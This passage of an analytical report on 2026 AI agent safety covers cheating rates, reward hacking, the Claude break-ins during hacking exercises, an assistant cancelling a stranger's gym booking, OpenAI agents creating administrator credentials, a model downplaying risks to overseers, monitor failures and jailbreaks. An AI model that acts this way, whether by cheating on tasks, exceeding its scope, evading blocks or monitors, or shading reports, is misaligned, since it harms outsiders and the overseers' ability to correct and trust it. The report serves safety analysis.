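| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20 tested, were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Small differences between models mean little because the test is small. If each scenario had a single variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and Astra's 0.8% would be one run. The 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is close to the rate of the best Gemini 4 model. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

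The average combines behavior of very different seriousness, from fooling a scorer, which harms nobody outside the test, to deleting a colleague's file. It can also be unclear whether an agent has cheated at all. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability to play chess" and left a strong chess program available. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra didn't use the program in any of five games. That is a small sample. Even if Astra's true rate of using the program were 45%, it would go five games without using it about one time in 20. Still, the drop suggests that Astra had read the original rule loosely and was willing to follow a clearer one.

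### Comparing cheating with misuse

Three of the newest models have results on both kinds of test:

| Model | Chemical break rate | Biological break rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but this is weak evidence with so few models. If cheating were unrelated to misuse, the order of the cheating rates would still match that of the break rates one time in six. Two of the models also come from the same company and generation, so this is close to a single comparison between OpenAI and Google, which would favor OpenAI half the time by chance.

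Even a firm correlation would not show that refusals cause restraint. A developer that spends heavily on safety may train better refusals and also remove more of the flawed training tasks that reward cheating. Each effort would lower one of the rates without affecting the other. The break rate also partly measures filters, which would not be expected to trigger when an agent clears a build cache. A more informative experiment would change the refusals within one model. Running SecureBio's early and updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra through Gray Swan's scenarios would show whether the changes that restored the refusals also reduced cheating.

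Other results don't fit either explanation well. Grok 4.7 refused most of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, yet it cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest compliance rate in Arena's test, but according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Moonshot was among the developers whose models cheated most. Anthropic's results range from 4.1% for Opus 5.5 to 14.1% for Opus 5, so a company's general level of care can't explain all the differences.

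The same companies don't quite lead on other measures of how agents behave, though they should if general care explains most of the pattern. Gray Swan tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest break rates, 2.3% and 2.5% over 15 attacks, and the Claude models were close behind.

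Other tests cast some doubt on the low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one of METR's programming tests. The company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different programming test, and the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Yet Opus 4.8 had some of the strongest safeguards in both BioTIER and FAR.AI's tests. Looking up an answer is a minor offense, but it shows that a model can be strict about harmful requests and still cheat on its own tasks.

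Cheating is even more common when the task is hacking. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security challenges and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models in AISI's hacking tests cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

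Kouremetis also tested prompts that forbade cheating. The strictest listed the banned methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a much smaller effect than the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI reported for its product's instructions and software. Four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

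### Claude's four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. The company found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

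| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Broke into its target's neighbors on the network after the target shut down | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
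| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | It ran out of budget |

The hacking filters that come with Anthropic's public models were off, as is usual in tests of this kind. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox, which failed, and the models' own training. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the training had failed too. It said Claude had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whichever way let it continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

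The company then checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three July incidents. Like OpenAI, it ran these checks on records of past runs, not on live agents.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's filters for hacking | Would have blocked all three |
| Filter on risky actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that can stop a run in progress | Caught this kind of behavior reliably |
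| New monitors that review the reasoning afterward | Caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

The first row is the best evidence that a safeguard against misuse can also prevent unexpected actions. The filters worked partly because Claude had been told to hack something and all its mistakes took the form of hacking. They would have had nothing to detect in the build cache. The monitor in the last row missed the problem because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

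The four incidents do not show that Claude is less restrained than other models. Felony Bench, an informal tally of cases in which AI agents affected outsiders, lists eight each for Anthropic and OpenAI up to August 2026, one for Meta, and none for Google or Moonshot. The companies whose models have the strongest refusals therefore have the most recorded cases, but the tally can include only what companies disclose, and probably few have searched as many transcripts as Anthropic. Some of the cases also share a cause. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models both escaped during tests by Irregular, the company whose error also let an OpenAI model reach a real website.

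### Unexpected actions in ordinary use

Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. A case from Australia casts some doubt on this. In August 2026, ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the gym's website and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.

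The assistant answered Andrew's question by testing a cancellation on a stranger. It had discovered that the website didn't check who was canceling a reservation. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it wrote in a reply quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), adding that the cancellation had gone through and Andrew was now third. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not reverse it.

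The harm was one lost place on a waiting list, though some retellings exaggerate it into several canceled bookings. The case is useful because it did not come from a test. Willison (2026) identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, a program that can work with different companies' models, running Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's public safeguards were therefore presumably on but did not prevent the cancellation. The evidence is weaker than for the four break-ins because it comes from one user's account rather than from transcripts that the developer has examined.

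In a second Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public medicine spending got around repeated access blocks on the country's Medicare statistics service on June 18, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm from AI. Officials said the agent opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, but they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. It is unclear whether a customer or OpenAI had assigned the research, so the case may not count as ordinary use. The task itself was innocent, and a model would have had no reason to refuse it.

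### Why refusals miss what happens midway

In the gym case, the harmful step was an ordinary cancellation request, harmful only because the reservation belonged to someone else. A filter that looks for attack code would have found none, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would have had to refuse a question about a waiting list. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace made a similar point to TechRadar about the attack on Hugging Face, saying that each action can look acceptable while the whole chain does harm.

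Training may also make a model more willing to cut corners while its refusals improve. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach agents to finish long tasks. This method rewards results, so if a shortcut earns the reward, the model learns the shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with built-in temptations, such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading function. More reinforcement learning was associated with more cheating on the same tasks.

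A model that learns to cheat on some training tasks may also misbehave on other tasks. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. If that holds generally, fixing the training tasks would reduce unexpected actions more than additional refusal training would.

Anthropic's experiments on the four incidents show how a model's restraint weakens during a task. Researchers returned to points in the Mythos 5 transcript just before harmful actions, inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and let the model continue from there:

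| Position of the reminder | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns is a small part of a transcript of nearly 1,900 actions. The result may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that standing instructions sharply reduce attacks, because those instructions are in place before the agent has settled on a plan, while Anthropic's reminders came after. It suggests that once an agent is carrying out a plan, the limit needs to be applied again at each risky step, which a reviewer that checks actions one by one can do. Arena's finding that models often use a tool before refusing, even when the request itself is harmful, is another reason to check actions as well as answers.

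Different models seem to stop in response to different kinds of information. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading. A firm message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. None of the original prompts specified which systems were off limits, so the incident might have been prevented if the model had been told clearly who had authorized what.

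Giving a model a way to quit also helps. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its task impossible by accidentally cutting off its own target. It tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work, and it then went looking elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. Both remedies are easy to implement, and neither involves refusing dangerous requests.

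### Whether models behave differently when they notice a test

All the rates above would be misleading if models behave better when they recognize a test. A capable model may recognize an artificial situation even when the scenarios are private, as Gray Swan's are. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are better at this than Grok 4.7, that could explain some of their lead. Reading their reasoning would not settle the question, since OpenAI has found that models in the Astra class can evade its reasoning monitors when told to.

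Anthropic's evidence points mainly the other way. Its researchers simulated the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might have held back on the real internet, so the test may overstate the danger.

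That comforting reading is hard to accept because Mythos 5 also wrote that it was only in a test during the original incident, when this was false. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript in isolation, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled about 1% that way. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays. Mythos 5's claim that it was in a test seems to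 have served more to justify its actions than to determine them.

Mythos 5 also shows a small sign of adjusting to its audience. When researchers asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. These figures describe the model's statements rather than its actions, but a model that plays down risks to its overseers would also make test results look better than they should.

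A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will behave worse in real use, while one that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real may behave better. A cheating rate may therefore need correcting in either direction, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior as serious as that of Mythos 5. Anthropic has since added an exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution. Records of real use avoid the ambiguity of test results, but calculating a rate from them also requires knowing how many similar tasks went well, and nobody has published that number for the gym and Medicare cases.

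## Shutting off a hosted model that the public already uses

The developer of a hosted model can still close accounts, tighten a filter, send some requests to a weaker model, restore an older version or suspend the model after the public has started using it. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. The shutdown took less than five hours, but it cut off every customer, including many whom the government had not asked Anthropic to exclude.

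### What a developer can still change

| Measure | How fast it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Close an account | At once, after any review | The user, and sometimes the user's whole organization |
| Tighten a filter | Hours for a new threshold, days or weeks for a newly trained classifier | People whose harmless requests resemble the blocked ones |
| Send requests to a weaker model | At once, if the routing already exists | People with difficult but harmless tasks |
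| Restore an older version | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | Everyone who needs what the newer version does better |
| Suspend the model | Under five hours for Claude Fable 5 | Every user |

Closing an account is the most precise of these measures. With GPT-5.6, suspicious behavior can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A ban works against a known person who misuses the model, but the next person can exploit the same weakness. It also does little about unexpected actions by the model. Banning Andrew, whose assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, would not have made the assistant safer for other people.

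Tightening a hosted model's filter protects against all users at once, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its hacking filters to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only these requests, not the dangerous ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

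Sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, makes mistaken blocks less disruptive. But it protects people only if Opus 4.8 can't carry out the dangerous task either.

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o after an update made the model excessively flattering. Within three days of the update, it had changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap and begun the rollback, which took about a day. Rolling back works when the update caused the problem, but it is less suitable for a jailbreak, which may work on the older version too. Older models can also have weaker safeguards, as AISI's timed attacks showed.

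### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), based on sources on both sides, reports that Amazon told US officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is both a cloud provider and a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

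Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown, so Americans could in principle have kept their access. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended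 both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the results of a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model was still replying just before 9:58 p.m. At 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8 instead. The technical work of shutting off the model may have taken less time, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials were also arguing their case to the government after they learned that the controls were coming.

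The shutdown affected ordinary customers as well as the Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been available for three days, so that figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it, not just those who had tried it.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms worldwide on July 1. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterward, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable 5. A likely reason is that Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, so the government could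 approve them as a group. A developer that knows who its users are can shut off and restore access selectively, which Anthropic could not do with Fable 5.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was minor. On June 12, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said that in a demonstration it had seen, this revealed a few simple vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

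Anthropic's June 30 account added that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. Anthropic then tested at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

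Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she said the technique consisted of three words, "Fix this code". She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. Anthropic chose her, so she was not fully independent, but she had read the evidence.

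David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's claim that Amodei refused and that the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's complaint that it had received no specifics, but they could both be true if officials described the problem only in general terms. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also mentioned reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, which could explain some of the alarm regardless of how serious the jailbreak was.

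Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic examined what people had done with the technique and found that they could do the same with weaker models. The government had reason to ask what else the technique might lead to, because only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none exceeded Mythos's capabilities. On that view, a small flaw in Fable 5's filters matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's.

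The published evidence favors Anthropic's view of how serious this technique was. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and nothing public about Amazon's report suggests that it contained one. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. But that is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the comparison with other models is also Anthropic's.

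After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer.
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

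Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on breadth. It might score high on discoverability, since it only requires typing three words. A scale like this would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed, but the draft does not settle how much each criterion should count. Someone worried mainly about how easily the technique could spread might still have called for a shutdown.

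### What changed before the return

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behavior described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The controls lasted 18 days, so building and testing the classifier took at most that long. It may have taken less, because negotiations took up some of that time.

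Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, so the change did little to keep attackers from getting this help. Its main benefit may be to block an approach that someone could have developed into a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5.

The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days of the return, users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and was blocking basic questions in biology. Measured by the number of requests sent to a weaker model, the disruption is still small compared with that of the suspension, when all of Fable's users had to use Opus 4.8 or something else for about 19 days. If the new filter wrongly diverts an extra 1% of requests (a hypothetical figure), it would take 1,900 days, or more than five years, to divert as many. This comparison doesn't account for the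 filter's mistakes repeatedly affecting the same people, mainly programmers, while the suspension affected everyone equally.

Anthropic also changed how it handles new jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through the platform HackerOne. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to give it the new safeguards to test. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

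### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

OpenAI responded differently to its own incident a month later, the attack on Hugging Face. It restricted access to the internal prototype but kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the market.

Locking away the prototype took longer than shutting off Fable 5, even though only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used it. OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running on July 20, a day after the security alert on its own network. By July 23, it had shut down the known work involving the prototype's model family and locked down the parameters, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On July 28, it announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. A day later, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was getting little use.

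The delay probably reflects how research models are stored. The public reaches a hosted model through a few services that the developer can close. During research, a company saves many intermediate versions of a model and trains new ones from them, so it has to find them all before it can restrict access to them. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

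The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks after it helped researchers find some minor flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available even though it had taken part in a real attack. Amazon had gotten past the same safeguards that Fable's users had. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, however, had filters and other safeguards that were missing from the July test, so the attack was only indirect evidence about that version. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, whereas OpenAI was free to decide for itself and kept its model available.

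OpenAI's choice was defensible, but it depended on safeguards that the company had not yet fully tested against this kind of behavior. On August 6, it released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and gave free users unlimited text chats with the related GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly three weeks before it published preliminary results on those safeguards. Everyday chat gives a model far fewer chances to attack anything than a hacking test does, so the wider access may have added little risk. The case for caution was stronger for Codex, where the model acts as an agent.

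OpenAI's response mostly affected its own research. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI said this caused significant expense and delay. A developer may find it easier to slow down work on unreleased models than to withdraw one that customers already pay for.

### Several versions under one name

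The August update also shows why withdrawing "GPT-5.6 Sol" can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a new version for ordinary chats, while Codex and ChatGPT Work, the company's product for longer tasks, kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the update, distinguishes the versions by month and states that the August models do not replace the July ones. GPT-5.6 Luna also had two versions, so OpenAI was running four models under two names. A subscriber who moved from a chat to Codex could switch models without seeing a different name.

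The two versions of Sol performed differently when OpenAI tested their trained refusals without the filters. A higher score means safer answers:

| Type of prompt | Sol, July version | Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, from real use | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Hacking, synthetic | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Biology, severe risk | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Biology, dual-use | 91.1% | 94.5% |

The August version did better on hacking prompts taken from real use and worse on synthetic ones. Some of these small differences may be due to chance, and OpenAI judged the two versions about equal on biology. A jailbreak that works on one version may still fail on the other, so OpenAI would have to test any new jailbreak on both.

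Fixing the problem could also take more than one step. OpenAI uses the same system-level safeguards for both versions, so a stricter filter could protect both at once. A weakness in the trained refusals would be harder to fix, because the company would have to retrain and retest each version separately. If OpenAI withdrew only the August version, the July version would keep running in Codex, where it can do more than write text.

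Parallel versions can also help a developer reverse a bad update. Because the July version was still in use, OpenAI could have quickly sent chat users back to it if the August update had gone wrong.

Testing and vetted access add more versions. For the August update, OpenAI ran its hacking tests on near-final versions of Sol and Luna, not the released ones. It said it added no training meant to improve hacking ability in between, so the results are a reasonable guide to capability. They are a weaker guide to whether a particular jailbreak works, since even a small change in training can affect refusals.

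### Users who depend on a model

Fable's users had no notice that they would lose the model, whereas OpenAI gives users weeks or months to prepare for a model's retirement when there is no emergency. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026) gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, both older models with limited use.

People can strongly resist even a planned change, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company retired it in February 2026, despite petitions in which users called it their "best friend" or "a mirror", according to TokenFeed.

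OpenAI could wait because it was replacing a product rather than stopping an attack. In an emergency, the same pressure would give a developer a reason to try a narrow fix first, even if only a suspension would be reliable. Financial risk adds to that pressure. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, named the June suspension as the kind of event that could recur and significantly harm its reputation.

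Customer dependence was less of an obstacle to shutting off Fable 5 than it would be with most models. Few customers could have built much on it in three days, and they could return to Opus 4.8, which many had been using the week before. A model that has been on the market for a year is harder to remove because companies have adjusted their software to its behavior, and some have agents in the middle of long jobs. A sudden cutoff could itself cause accidents by leaving a database half moved or a repair half finished. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping a tested replacement ready and telling customers in advance which model would take over.

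### What a shutdown cannot undo

Suspending a model stops it from giving new answers, but users keep the ones they already have. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw between June 9 and June 12 still knew about the flaw on June 13, and anyone who had saved working attack code could still use it. The fix has to come from whoever maintains the vulnerable software, rather than from the AI company.

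Anthropic keeps records of Fable's traffic for 30 days, so it can at least check which other accounts used a technique and what they received, and can then warn the owners of the affected software. This depends on finding the problem in time. Records from launch day would have reached the 30-day limit on July 9, eight days after Fable 5 came back.

Programs that an agent installs and passwords that it copies can still work after its model is shut off. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents installed a program on the company's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Shutting off the model would have stopped that agent from sending commands, but the program would have kept checking for them until someone removed it. The agents had also copied passwords and access keys, which stay valid until their owners replace them. When OpenAI contacted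 Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI had to do a similar cleanup on its own network. In the first hours of July 20, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also began rebuilding an entire cluster of machines. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used these to create new administrator credentials for themselves, so locking away the prototype a week earlier would not have been enough to keep them out.

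## Why downloadable models cannot be recalled

Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 in one evening because every copy ran on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control permanently. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it wrote that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

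### The tools that stop working

Every way of containing a hosted model relies on users' requests passing through servers the developer controls. People who run a downloaded copy don't send requests to those servers, so the developer's measures affect only those who still use its own service.

| Measure | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Close an account | People with their own copy don't need an account |
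| Tighten a filter | Private copies run with whatever filter their owners choose, or none |
| Send requests to a weaker model | Private copies keep answering everything themselves |
| Publish a corrected version | It reaches only the people who choose to download it |
| Suspend the model | The developer's service closes and all other copies keep working |
| Search records of past use | The developer has no records from private copies |

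Releasing a corrected version of a downloadable model is the closest a developer can come to patching it. Patches work fairly well for ordinary programs because a security flaw usually endangers the person running the program, who therefore wants the update. Weak refusals mostly endanger other people, so someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to replace a compliant model with a stricter one. Corrected versions help more when a model takes unexpected actions, because a company whose agent deletes the wrong files will want a better agent. But the company has to hear about the problem first, and the developer has no complete list of users to notify.

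Deleting the official download stops people from getting the model from that page. Copies that people have already downloaded keep working, and their owners can upload them elsewhere. The same is true of altered versions that people have published under other names.

Companies that host open-weight models for others could partly contain them by adding a filter or dropping a model. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. But each host would have to decide for itself whether to restrict a model, and a user turned away by one host could try another.

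### How far GLM-5.3 spread in nine days

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights at first. It said that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and that the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards before release, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, and by September 6 the model's page there, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads.

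This figure does not show how many people have the model. One company's servers may download the same files many times, and people can share copies without adding to the count. The page also listed 40 derived models. Three were versions that someone had trained further, and the other 37 were quantized, meaning they store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. If Z.ai deleted its own page, Hugging Face would still have to remove the derived models separately, and the list leaves out any that people kept private.

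The main practical obstacle to running GLM-5.3 is its size. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, which must refer to a heavily compressed version, since it works out to about 2.3 bits per parameter. Few people own a machine with that much memory, but they can rent one, and CAISI ran the previous model, GLM-5.2, on cloud servers. The size keeps out many casual users but not an organized group with money. A cloud company could cut off a customer who misused the model, if it knew what the customer was running.

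Nobody keeps a register of copies, so researchers have to search for them. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) reports that in a 293-day study, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms. In hundreds of cases, someone had removed the safeguards. A search like this would probably miss a model on a computer that can't be reached from the internet.

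### Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model, and anyone with a copy can remove them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to alter one themselves. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered to remove the ability to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). That count covers only one method of removing it. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by MIT researcher Casper (2025), put the number of models deliberately trained to lack safeguards at about 7,000.

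These totals count uploads, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. Many are probably variants of small or old models that could not help much with an attack. The researcher Rambhatla points out in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the danger grows as open-weight models improve.

CAISI describes its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompts. Such results still help predict what happens when people use the model unaltered, as most customers of a hosting company presumably do.

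### What evaluators found in leading Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. The tests included what CAISI calls agent hijacking, the use of indirect prompt injection to divert an agent from its task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents based on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

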